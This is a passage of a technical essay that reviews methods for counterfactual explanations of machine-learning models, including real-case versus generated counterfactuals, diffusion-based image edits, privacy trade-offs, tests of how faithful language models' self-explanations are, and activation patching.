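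The route also may not be one that anyone has followed, because the training data usually record many people at a single point in time. A chain of applicants with incomes of 30, 33, 36 and 39 thousand shows that people exist at each level, but not that anyone has moved from one level to the next. Those with higher incomes may have had different careers from the start. To find out which changes people make, the bank would need records of the same people over several years.

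FACE also needs a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a widely available version stores a table with an entry for every pair of cases. The census income data covers 48,842 people, so the table would have about 2.4 billion entries and take up 19 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The researchers therefore ran FACE on a sample of the data, which may leave out the cases that connect one region to another. They also used only the counterfactual at the end of the route and applied its changes in a random order.

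### Wrong labels and missing neighbours

A real case can have the wrong label. Suppose a clerk records a defaulted loan as repaid, and the bank later trains a model to predict repayment. If the model predicts default for this customer, NICE will reject the case, because it requires the prediction to match the record. But if the model has memorised the mistake, its prediction will match the record and the case will pass this check.

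Checking that cases are correctly classified still seems to help. Brughmans and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals found for one model were also valid for another trained on the same data. With the check, 94% of the neighbours found for the neural network were also valid for the random forest, compared with 86% for the What-If Tool, which searches all cases. For neighbours found for the random forest and tested on the network, the figures were closer, at 81% and 79%. The two searches also scaled distances slightly differently, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

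Fixed features make the shortage of close neighbours worse. If an explanation must not change four yes/no features, and each splits the data evenly and independently, only a sixteenth of the cases will match the applicant on all four. If NICE may not copy the neighbour's sex or nationality, it can run out of features to copy before it reaches a valid counterfactual, so full coverage is no longer guaranteed. The bank can avoid this by searching only among people who share the applicant's fixed features, but it may then find no suitable neighbour.

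*Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods by using each to look for five counterfactuals per person in the census data and a set of German credit records. One method, DiCE-KDTree, returns only real cases from the training data. The other three create new ones, through random sampling, a genetic algorithm, or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. DiCE-KDTree found no counterfactuals for the most average person in the census data when the researchers held marital status, race, country and sex fixed.

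Yuan and colleagues conclude that created counterfactuals do better than natural ones on validity and privacy. Their figures give only weak support for the claim about validity:

| Method | Validity, census | Validity, German credit | Distance to the data, census | Distance to the data, German credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.965 | 1.000 | 8.184 | 13.784 |
| Random sampling | 0.760 | 1.000 | 1.933 | 2.681 |
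| Genetic algorithm | 0.760 | 1.000 | 8.031 | 13.429 |
| Real cases | 0.760 | 1.000 | 8.000 | 13.000 |

Only one of the three kinds of created counterfactual did better than the real cases, and only in one data set. Validity here is the share of people for whom at least one of the five counterfactuals worked. All three methods had a validity of exactly 76%, which would be a surprising coincidence given how different they are. They come from the same software package, so a shared setting or a fault in the test may explain the identical results.

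The distances to the data also look wrong. They should measure how far each counterfactual is from the nearest training case, so a real training case should score zero. Instead, the real cases scored exactly 8 and 13, the numbers of categorical features in the two data sets. This would happen if the program had stored the categories in different forms and counted every one as a mismatch. These distances aren't evidence that real cases are implausible until someone repeats the measurement.

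### Whose record is it?

The privacy argument doesn't depend on these figures, and Yuan and colleagues didn't measure privacy. A natural counterfactual is a real person's record. If the bank shows an applicant a customer who earns £42,000, has one debt and lives in the same small town, she may recognise him. Yuan and colleagues call this a linkage attack, which means using background knowledge to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data.

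Showing only the features that differ does not fully protect the privacy of the customer used as the counterfactual. If the applicant knows that he is a real customer, she also knows that he matches her on every feature the bank left out. The fewer differences the bank shows, the more of his features she can infer from her own. If a natural counterfactual differs from her only in income, the explanation reveals his whole record.

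Assembled counterfactuals reveal less, because a reader can't tell which of the unmentioned features the neighbour shares with the applicant. But the copied values are still real. The $5,178 in the NICE example is one person's exact capital gain, and somebody who submits many slightly different applications could collect several values from the same neighbour. With FACE, the bank could expose more than one person if it showed every case along the route.

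Perturbed counterfactuals don't contain anyone's record, but they can reveal the model. In the two-feature loan model, anyone with two different counterfactuals exactly on the decision boundary can draw the whole line. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that created counterfactuals are vulnerable to this attack, called model extraction. Model extraction mainly threatens the bank, while a leaked record harms a customer who never asked for an explanation.

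How serious the privacy problem is depends on who reads the explanation. A customs officer or a hospital doctor may already have permission to see the stored cases, but a loan applicant doesn't. For readers like her, Yuan and colleagues mention k-anonymous counterfactuals, each of which fits at least k people. The bank might say "an income of 35 to 40 thousand" instead of giving one customer's income. A range can protect the customer, but some of the incomes in it may not be enough to get the loan. With two debts, the applicant needs 37.5 thousand, so the bank would still refuse her at 35 thousand.

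## Generating counterfactuals with a model of the data

A bank can avoid showing an applicant another customer's record by training a second model on all its records and using it to generate new, realistic applications. This protects customers only if the second model hasn't memorised individual records. A generated application can be closer to the applicant's own than any stored one, and the second model keeps the search away from applications that nobody would submit.

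### Searching through codes

The second model is often an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers called a code, and its generator G turns a code z back into an input. A short code can't hold every detail, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in the training data, and a typical code produces something that resembles those data. To find a counterfactual, a program alters the code instead of the input:

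minimise loss(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z))

The two terms play the same roles as in Wachter's objective, but λ now multiplies the distance, so a larger λ keeps the counterfactual closer to the original input.

The earlier applicant has an average income and an average credit limit, and the bank approves anyone whose two values add up to at least 2. If the two values nearly always rise together, an autoencoder with a single number as its code might learn G(z) = (z, z). The search then raises her code from 0 to 1, which gives an application with both values at 1. It can't return an income of 2 with an average credit limit, because no code produces that application.

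REVISE, which Shalmali Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches in this way. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, present a simpler version without the distance term. They tried it on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. To turn a 4 into a 9, the program does the following:

1. Encode the image of the 4 to get its code.
2. Generate an image from the code and run the classifier on it.
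3. Measure the gap between the classifier's probability for "9" and a target of 0.5, and compute how a small change in each number of the code would affect that gap.
4. Move the code a small step in the direction that reduces the gap, then generate and check again. Stop when the gap is small enough.

The search stays near the original image only because it starts there and stops at the first success. In one example, the open top of a 4 gains a curve and begins to close. Some differences between the original and the counterfactual may come from the autoencoder, though, since it doesn't copy even an unaltered image perfectly.

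| Method | Realism score | Pixels changed | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search on pixels | 0.098 | 77.5% | 0.3 |
| The same, MAD-scaled distance | 0.117 | 38.4% | 0.4 |
| Prototype method | 0.133 | 16.8% | 15.4 |
| Latent-CF | 0.135 | 24.2% | 1.1 |

The original images scored 0.137 for realism, so Latent-CF's score was very close to theirs. But the score only averages how common each pixel's brightness is among real images of the target digit. An image made by taking each pixel from a different real 9 would also score well, even if it were unrecognizable.

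### Penalties, uncertainty and a different distance

The prototype method in the table, published by Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise in 2019, alters the pixels directly but adds penalties to the objective. One is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which NICE also uses to detect unusual inputs. Another is the distance to a class prototype. To turn a 4 into a 9, the program finds the K real 9s whose codes are closest to the code of the 4, averages those codes, and penalises the altered image for being far from the average. This steers the search towards the kind of 9 that most resembles the original. The penalties discourage unrealistic inputs but don't rule them out, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the method still made some stray changes away from the digit's outline.

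The ensemble method of Schut and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't need an autoencoder. It looks for an input that is typical of the target class, meaning one with a high p(x′ | y′). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(y′ | x′) · p(x′). The classifier already estimates p(y′ | x′), and the method uses agreement among the networks as a proxy for p(x′), which measures how common the input is. It needs no separate penalty for uncertainty, because raising the networks' average probability for the target class to 1 also removes the uncertainty. But networks can agree about inputs unlike any they have seen, so they might all approve an applicant with an income of £10 million.

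Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, change the distance instead. If d measures only how far the counterfactual is from the original, nothing connects the counterfactual to the data. They treat the original and its counterfactual as two related draws from the same distribution. Suppose this distribution is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the covariance between the two draws is αΣ, where α is between 0 and 1. Given the original x, the counterfactual then has the mean

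(1 − α)μ + αx

When α is 1, the counterfactual is the original, and when α is 0, it is an unrelated draw from the data. The search looks near this mean for a point that gives the desired output. It measures nearness by Mahalanobis distance, which treats a change as small if it follows the correlations in the data. With a correlation of 0.9 between income and credit limit, raising both by 1 moves our average applicant a distance of about 1.0, while raising income alone by 2 moves her 4.6. The bank can lock a feature by making its values in the two draws perfectly correlated.

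Williams and colleagues put this distance into Wachter's method, DiCE, FACE and growing spheres, and tested each on four data sets. In all 16 comparisons, more of the counterfactual's five nearest real cases had the desired label. But the counterfactual was further from the original in Euclidean distance in 15 of them, though often only slightly, and in 12 it contained more unnecessary changes, which one could undo without losing the new output.

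Mahalanobis distance itself tends to produce such changes. Suppose the bank's model ignores credit limits and approves anyone with an income of at least 1. The closest counterfactual raises the applicant's income by 1 and her credit limit by 0.9, because people with higher incomes usually have higher limits.

### Diffusion models for images

For photographs, most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. These methods add noise to the original photograph and then remove it in steps, changing the image slightly at each step to raise the classifier's score for the target class. The denoising suppresses many changes that would make the image unrealistic, and a penalty for differing from the original can keep the result similar to it.

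*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret et al., 2022) presents DiME, which uses this approach to add or remove a smile in photographs of celebrities, or to make a face look older or younger. The same group's ACE (2023) filters the classifier's gradients through the noising and denoising steps, then restores original pixels to keep the change small. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) restricts all changes to a part of the image chosen in advance.

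In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, because the gradients of such classifiers tend to follow visible features. At each step, their program takes this robust classifier's gradient and, if necessary, turns it to within 30° of the gradient of the classifier being explained. At the full 30°, the step has a component perpendicular to the explained classifier's gradient that is half the step's length, and the robust classifier alone determines the direction of that component.

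Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a search restricted to realistic images can still end at an adversarial example, because a classifier can respond erratically to small changes even among those images. They also care more about whether an image reveals what the classifier uses than about how good it looks. Their method, SCE, searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier to avoid erratic local responses. After finding one counterfactual, it locks the features it changed so that the next one has to differ. For example, if removing a bow tie changed the output, the next search can't alter the bow tie.

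DiDAE, a newer method that Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, does not use gradient search. It requires an existing image model that turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in which this list can change, ideally one for each concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves the list along one direction until it reaches the most extreme value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model then generates an image from the changed list.

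The researchers tested several methods on classifiers with a known flaw. One classified people as blond or not and had been trained on data in which hair colour was almost always linked to sex. Another detected tumours and had been trained on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis. The researchers added counterfactuals that changed only the irrelevant feature to the training data, kept the original label, and trained each classifier further. They then measured how much of its error on balanced, real images this had removed.

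| Method | Successful flips, faces | Counterfactuals per second, faces | Error removed, faces | Error removed, tumours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 20% | 0.02 | 16% | −4% |
| FastDiME | 8% | 1.5 | 13% | 15% |
| SCE | 97% | 0.02 | 23% | 22% |
| DiDAE | 59% | 14.3 | 36% | 35% |

A flip counts as successful here only if it carries over to related classifiers, which is a stricter test than validity. SCE had by far the most successful flips on faces but repaired the classifier less than DiDAE did. Bender and colleagues found that SCE often painted masks and textures onto faces, and they warn that an adversarial edit that works on several classifiers counts as a success just as a meaningful edit does. The reduction in the classifier's error after repair is therefore better evidence than the number of successful flips.

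The comparison still doesn't settle which method is best, because the results for DiME and SCE come from single runs and DiDAE's result on tumours varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. SCE also removed more error than DiDAE in a simpler test with artificial squares. DiDAE had trouble with more varied photographs too. When it changed the railway tracks in pictures of freight and passenger cars, it often redrew the whole scene.

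### Changing what came earlier

An autoencoder learns which features occur together but not which ones cause the others. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses causal relations to decide what else should change. In its example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. To work out what would have happened if Tom hadn't fallen, the influential theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl changes only the fall and leaves everything before it as it was, so Tom stands still while the bus brakes hard. But the data may contain nobody who managed this, in which case a model trained on them can't reliably predict what would happen next. It is more realistic to suppose that the bus slowed down gradually.

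Changing earlier events to make the supposition realistic is called backtracking. Hao and colleagues allow only as much of it as they need. Given a desired value for one variable, their method looks for the smallest total change to that variable and its causes. The new value of each must not be extreme, given the values of its own causes. More precisely, if F is the share of cases with the same causes that have a lower value, then

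ε < F < 1 − ε

for some small number ε.

Suppose that income affects credit limit, again with a correlation of 0.9, and we ask what would have followed if our average applicant's credit limit had been 2. Only about two in a million people with an average income have a limit that high. To make the higher limit just believable, the method raises her income by 0.42 if ε is 0.0001 and by 1.1 if ε is 0.01. This change to income is the backtracking. The causal model then determines everything that depends on the two values.

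Hao and colleagues used simulated data to compare the model's predictions with the true outcomes. In one case, the error was 2.31 when they changed only the requested variable and 0.03 when they also changed its cause. The average error for that kind of request fell by 62%. But their method predicts what would follow from a different change, so a smaller error doesn't mean it gave a better answer to the original question. The method also leaves out requests that it can't make realistic. When the requested variable had no causes in the model, these omissions alone reduced the error from 0.477 to 0.434. Someone must also supply the causal relations in advance.

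Hao and colleagues call their results "natural counterfactuals" too, but theirs are computed alternatives for the same person, and nobody with those values needs to exist. A real case from a data set belongs to someone else and may be an outlier that would fail their test. They also start with a change and ask what would follow, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with the output and looks for a change. They say their paper doesn't directly address counterfactual explanations, though they expect the idea to be relevant. A bank could use the idea to check its advice. If a higher income is realistic only with a new job, the advice should mention the job.

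### Realism that the classifier lacks

The main objection to using a model of the data is that its realism can hide the classifier's flaws. In a mild case we saw earlier, an applicant's credit limit rose by 0.9 although the bank's model did not use it, so she could easily conclude that her credit limit mattered.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network that classified over 90% of handwritten test digits correctly, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. The method of Schut and colleagues, which assumes that the classifier estimates its own uncertainty well, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE returned a believable 7. The network was highly confident that each image was a 7,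 so we can't use validity to choose the one that best explains the network. REVISE's image looks the most sensible, but an image didn't have to look that sensible for the network to classify it as a 7.

The same question arises with Williams and colleagues' images of clothing. When they turned an image of a bag into a T-shirt using ordinary Euclidean distance, the sleeves were only a noisy outline, but with their own distance measure the sleeves were clear. The classifier classified both images as T-shirts with 99% confidence, so clear sleeves weren't necessary for that result. The added clarity came from correlations in the training images.

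*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports an extreme test of the method that uses a robust second classifier. The classifier to be explained had random weights, so its gradients carried no information about the target class, but the robust classifier still gave the search meaningful directions. An explanation that looks sensible for a random classifier can't be describing what that classifier has learned. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) argues more generally that generative methods for images often give unfaithful explanations.

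Altmeyer and colleagues measure the problem by comparing each counterfactual with two distributions. It is plausible if it could be a draw from the real cases of the target class, and faithful if it could be a draw from what the classifier has learned about that class. To sample from the second distribution, they start with a random input and repeatedly move it towards a higher score for the class, adding some noise at each step. They then measure the counterfactual's average distance from these samples and from real cases.

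Their own method, ECCCo, has no generator. It adds two penalties to Wachter's distance term. One favours inputs with a high raw score for the target class, and the other discourages inputs for which several classes remain credible. These are some of their results for data on Californian house prices, where lower is better:

| Classifier | Method | Distance from real cases | Distance from the classifier's samples |
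| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter's | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | Wachter's | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic for both kinds of classifier, so a reader couldn't tell from their realism which kind had made the decision. ECCCo's became much more realistic when the classifier had learned more about the data. For those classifiers, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo, so plausibility and faithfulness conflict mainly when the classifier has learned something implausible.

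I find the comparison of realism more convincing than the measure of faithfulness. The faithfulness measure gives ECCCo an advantage, because ECCCo favours inputs with a high score for the target class and the samples that define faithfulness come from a search for high scores. Even so, ECCCo's lead for the ordinary networks was only about 7%.

The definition also has a problem. A classifier of this kind computes probabilities only from the differences between its raw scores, so adding the same amount to every class's score for some inputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it would change the samples, and therefore which counterfactuals count as faithful, so two classifiers that behave identically could have different "faithful" explanations.

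One reply to the main objection is that a valid counterfactual is true of the classifier however the program found it. The applicant would get the loan if she had a higher income and a higher credit limit. This doesn't show that both changes mattered, but the bank can check by undoing each one and running its model again. When it resets the credit limit, the loan is still approved, so the applicant learns that only the change in income mattered. The counterfactual that changes only her income describes a slightly less typical customer, but it is a better guide to the model.

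This check works for tables but is difficult for photographs, where a generator may change lighting, hair and background together. DiDAE's separate directions help because each edit is meant to change one concept. The program also checks that the real classifier's output changes after the diffusion model generates the image. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using images selected to make it rely on jets of water. A simplified copy of the classifier predicted that changing the water jet would alter the output for 444 images. The real classifier's output changed for 109 of them, and in 92 of those the edit had also moved the intended feature in the right direction. Another direction fell from 309 predicted changes to 4. The water jet still ranked first, so a generator doesn't always hide a classifier's flaw.

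A search that uses a generator can expose a classifier's reliance on the water jet, because realistic photographs of boats may or may not contain one. It would miss a classifier's sensitivity to faint noise, because a good generator produces no such noise. *Counterfactual Training* addresses this sensitivity by running a gradient search for counterfactuals of the training cases and using the results in training. For a finished classifier, an auditor would need to run at least one search without the generator to find out whether imperceptible changes can alter the decision.

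## Whether real cases show more than random changes

A search that has no generator can take its new values from chance or from other real cases. Keane and Smyth preferred real cases to what they call "blind" perturbation mainly because real cases are plausible. A stronger claim is that real cases also reveal more about the model, because they expose rules that random changes would miss. The argument has three steps:

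1. Features vary together in the world. Larger houses usually have more rooms, so a house and its real neighbours tend to differ in both.
2. A model may respond only to a combination of changes. Changing one feature at a time never produces the combination, and random changes seldom do.
3. People will use the model on cases like those in the data. Its output for such cases matters, whereas its output for a house with one room and 400 square metres may never affect anyone.

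### A rule with two conditions

Suppose a model classifies a house as expensive only if it has at least 4 rooms and at least 120 square metres. The owner of a house with 3 rooms and 80 square metres wants to know why hers isn't classified as expensive. Adding only rooms doesn't change the result, because the area is still too small, and adding only area doesn't change it, because there are still too few rooms. Someone who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But the nearest real house that the model classifies as expensive has 4 rooms and 125 square metres, which shows that changing both features is enough.

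A random search can find this combination too, but it may need many attempts. For example, a program might change two of a house's ten features in each attempt, drawing the number of rooms from 1 to 8 and the area from 20 to 220 square metres. Only one of the 45 possible pairs is the right one. Even with that pair, both values are high enough in only 5/8 × 1/2 = 31% of attempts, so the program succeeds about once in 144 attempts. Changing all ten features at once would succeed 31% of the time, but would leave eight irrelevant changes to undo.

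Every real case is also a possible input, so a search over all inputs could find anything that real cases reveal. Real cases are useful because they suggest which combinations to try first. This helps a lot compared with changing one feature at a time or sampling blindly, and probably less compared with a directed search.

By itself, though, the neighbour is as ambiguous as the grocer's payment was in the card example, because four simple rules fit:

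| House | Both needed | Area only | Rooms only | Either enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 rooms, 80 m² (original) | no | no | no | no |
| 4 rooms, 80 m² | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 rooms, 125 m² | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 rooms, 125 m² (neighbour) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the model uses area alone, the neighbour makes the number of rooms look relevant when it isn't, and the owner might divide a bedroom in two without changing the prediction. Resetting one feature at a time, as the bank did with the credit limit, reveals the mistake, because the model still classifies a house with 3 rooms and 125 square metres as expensive. If the model uses the two-condition rule instead, resetting either feature changes the output back.

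The real neighbour shows where the output changes, but identifying what changed it requires controlled resets. Finding the threshold of 120 square metres also requires perturbation.

### Testing explanations on real neighbours

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, rely on the argument for real cases, but they use the cases as test questions rather than as explanations. They wanted to know whether language models' explanations of their own answers are faithful. If an explanation is faithful, they reason, it should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Their test has four steps:

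1. A language model reads a description, for example of a patient, answers a yes/no question about it and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which settles whether the predictions were right.

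The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%.

The score depends heavily on the choice of similar questions, and Mayne and colleagues reject the usual ways of making them. Some earlier tests insert random words into the text, but these words often have nothing to do with the answer, and the result may make no sense even if a language model has checked it. Other tests change one concept at a time, so they can't show whether an explanation describes how concepts combine. A single change can also contradict the rest of the description. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to breast-cancer records, it produced a record of a patient aged 30 to 39 who had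 gone through menopause at 40 or later. Applied to employee records, it produced an executive earning less than $3,000 a month.

A counterfactual question can also differ too much from the original for the explanation to be useful. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. This doesn't help anyone predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

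They solved this by looking up existing records that differ from the original in one or two features. They first sorted numbers into ranges, so that ages of 42 and 48 both became "between 40 and 50". This made close neighbours much easier to find than in Keane and Smyth's count, where numbers had to match exactly. The test lost no information, since the language models also saw only the ranges. They skipped any record with fewer than ten close neighbours, and chose neighbours with a mix of true labels.

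They tested 18 language models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors. The explanations of every model helped, by between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible gain | "Highly misleading" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
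| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |

An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it, which happened in about 5% to 15% of cases. This measure doesn't account for whether the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been merely unhelpful.

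When a model from another family had given the same answer, its explanations worked almost as well as a model's own, with average scores of 28% to 33% compared with 30% to 36%. This may be partly because the questions were realistic. If models mostly agree about ordinary patients and employees, any sensible explanation of the subject will help a predictor, and stranger questions might be needed to show how one model differs from the others.

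The similar questions also differ from counterfactual explanations in that they need not change the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues balanced the records' true labels, not the models' outputs. When the first model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. The explanations therefore helped partly by showing that some differences don't change the model's answer, which a test using only valid counterfactuals would have missed.

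Mayne and colleagues give reasons to think that real cases make a better test than synthetic ones, but they don't compare the two on the same questions. The incoherent patient and the badly paid executive are chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such edits go wrong. The researchers did use edits written by a language model for questions about social stereotypes, where Qwen3-32B scored 9% and Gemma 3 27B scored 3%, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. But the subject had changed along with the method, and the models' explanations were also much less helpful on the only data set in the main experiment that dealt with moral dilemmas, so the low scores aren't evidence that edits make a worse test.

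In an additional experiment with Qwen3-32B, the score fell as Mayne and colleagues allowed the neighbours to differ in up to one, three and then five features. Testing only single changes would therefore have made this model's explanations look better than testing joint changes. The explanations may describe combinations of changes poorly, or answers about more distant neighbours may depend on knowledge the explanations didn't mention.

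The "real" data were also partly artificial. Mayne and colleagues list the employee records as synthetic, and they generated the moral dilemmas with a program. A direct comparison would use the same models and questions, change the same number of features each time, and vary only whether the altered description comes from an actual record.

### Edited reviews and matched reviews

People can write altered inputs that are realistic and still change only one thing. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, leaving everything else alone. If a customer praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, one rewrite might make the waiter friendly. The collection grew to 15,089 texts. Other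 crowdworkers then rated the texts, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

The argument for this work is almost the opposite of the argument for natural counterfactuals. Abraham and colleagues point out that pairs of reviews that differ in only one aspect don't normally occur. Restaurants with good food may also have good service, so comparing real reviews that praise the food with ones that criticise it could mix the effects of both. The edits separate them. When service changed from negative to positive, human readers' ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while those of a classifier based on the language model BERT rose by 1.42. For food, the figures were 1.84 and 1.90. The classifier seems to give service too much weight, which would be hard to establish from unedited reviews.

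Real reviews still did surprisingly well as substitutes for the edits. Abraham and colleagues tested how accurately explanation methods could predict the change in a classifier's output from an original review to its edited version. Their baseline found another customer's review with the same aspect values as the edited review, and used the classifier's output for that review in place of its output for the edited one. This baseline gave the best results overall, and only two of the six other methods matched the best result on any measure. However, the baseline had an advantage because it used predictions of all four aspect values, which most of the other methods didn't have.

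Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used the same reviews to compare real matches with edits written by language models. They also trained a better matching method, which looks for reviews that resemble the original in every aspect except the one that should change. The errors below are averages over five classifiers and three measures of distance, with the human edits as the standard:

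| Substitute for the human edit | Error with one text | Error with ten texts, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review, trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the same aspect values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random real review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The best matching method closed a little over a third of the gap between a random review and the best generated edit. Averaging over ten reviews helped because each match differs from the original in unrelated ways, such as mentioning another dish or being longer, and some of these differences cancel out. Averaging is useful for estimating an effect, but it doesn't give a person a single counterfactual to read.

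How strongly this result counts against using real cases depends on the question. The standard and the generated edits were all rewrites of the same review, so they naturally shared its style and length. A rewrite is the right standard for finding out what the classifier would do with this customer's review if the waiter had been friendly, but there is no particular reason to use one as the standard for finding out how the classifier treats the reviews it will receive in practice.

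The shortage of close matches was also part of the problem. Gat and colleagues searched only about 730 candidate reviews. When they added the human edits to the candidates, the error fell to 0.09, so the method could find a very close match when there was one. They had trained it partly on edits by ChatGPT, so finding the best real matches still depended on invented reviews. Once the method was trained, though, matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits.

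### Noise or another landmark

Researchers face a similar choice when they study how a language model works internally. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they want to know which parts of the network supply the answer. A common technique, activation patching, works with the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
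2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with the stored ones. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that component probably matters.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt the prompt. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Eiffel Tower". The other swaps these words for similar ones, such as "Colosseum". The swap gives the model an ordinary sentence, whereas the noise gives it numbers that correspond to no words. The swap still isn't a natural counterfactual, because the researchers choose the new words.

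The two ways of corrupting the prompt led to different conclusions. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, adding noise made one group of middle layers look especially important for recalling facts. Swapping words made this peak in importance much weaker, and across several settings the peak was two to five times as high with noise. In a smaller model, Zhang and Nanda looked for the components that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified 13 relevant attention heads, the components that move information between words. When importance was measured by the probability of the right name, each method found a different set of 6 of these heads.

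Zhang and Nanda suspect that the results differ because noise disrupts the model's normal workings. One attention head normally helps by signalling that a name has appeared twice, but under noise it seemed to hurt performance. Its usual pattern of attention had largely disappeared, presumably because the head works directly on the noisy numbers. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the results with noise are wrong. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. On balance, they recommend swapping words rather than adding noise.

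Part of the difference may come from what each method tests rather than from realism. Swapping in the Colosseum tests why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", and leaves unchanged whatever the two landmarks share. Noise provides no such alternative, because the corrupted prompt has no particular answer of its own. Components that recognise any landmark could therefore matter under noise but hardly matter under the swap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) says that different corrupted prompts give different information, and recommends testing a range of them.

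Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, that starting from real inputs isn't enough to keep the activations realistic. In their example, the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box lined up with the axes. Counterfactuals assembled from parts of different real cases can be unrealistic for the same reason.

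Grant and colleagues also found such departures in three widely used techniques, including one that moves activations only along an average direction. But unrealistic activations don't always mislead. If the direction in which they are unusual doesn't affect the rest of the network, the output is the same as for a natural case, just as a purple front door doesn't change the prediction of a model that doesn't use door colour. Unrealistic activations are harmful when they switch on a part of the network that natural inputs don't. The model may then give the expected answer through an unexpected mechanism, and the researcher wrongly takes this as confirmation.

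Nobody knows how common the harmful cases are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites one group that demonstrated such an idle route and another that disputed how often it occurs in practice. Grant and colleagues' remedy trains the altered activations to stay closer to natural ones, but the paper also notes that this reduces departures in general without targeting the harmful ones. If that is right, how unusual an altered input looks is an imperfect guide to whether it will mislead, for houses as well as for activations.

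### What real cases can't separate

Suppose that every house in the data with at least 4 rooms has at least 120 square metres, and every house with fewer rooms has less than 120. The four rules in the table above then give the same output for every real house, so we can't distinguish them using natural counterfactuals, however many we collect. We can distinguish them using an invented house with 4 rooms and 80 square metres, which is useful because that combination doesn't occur in the data.

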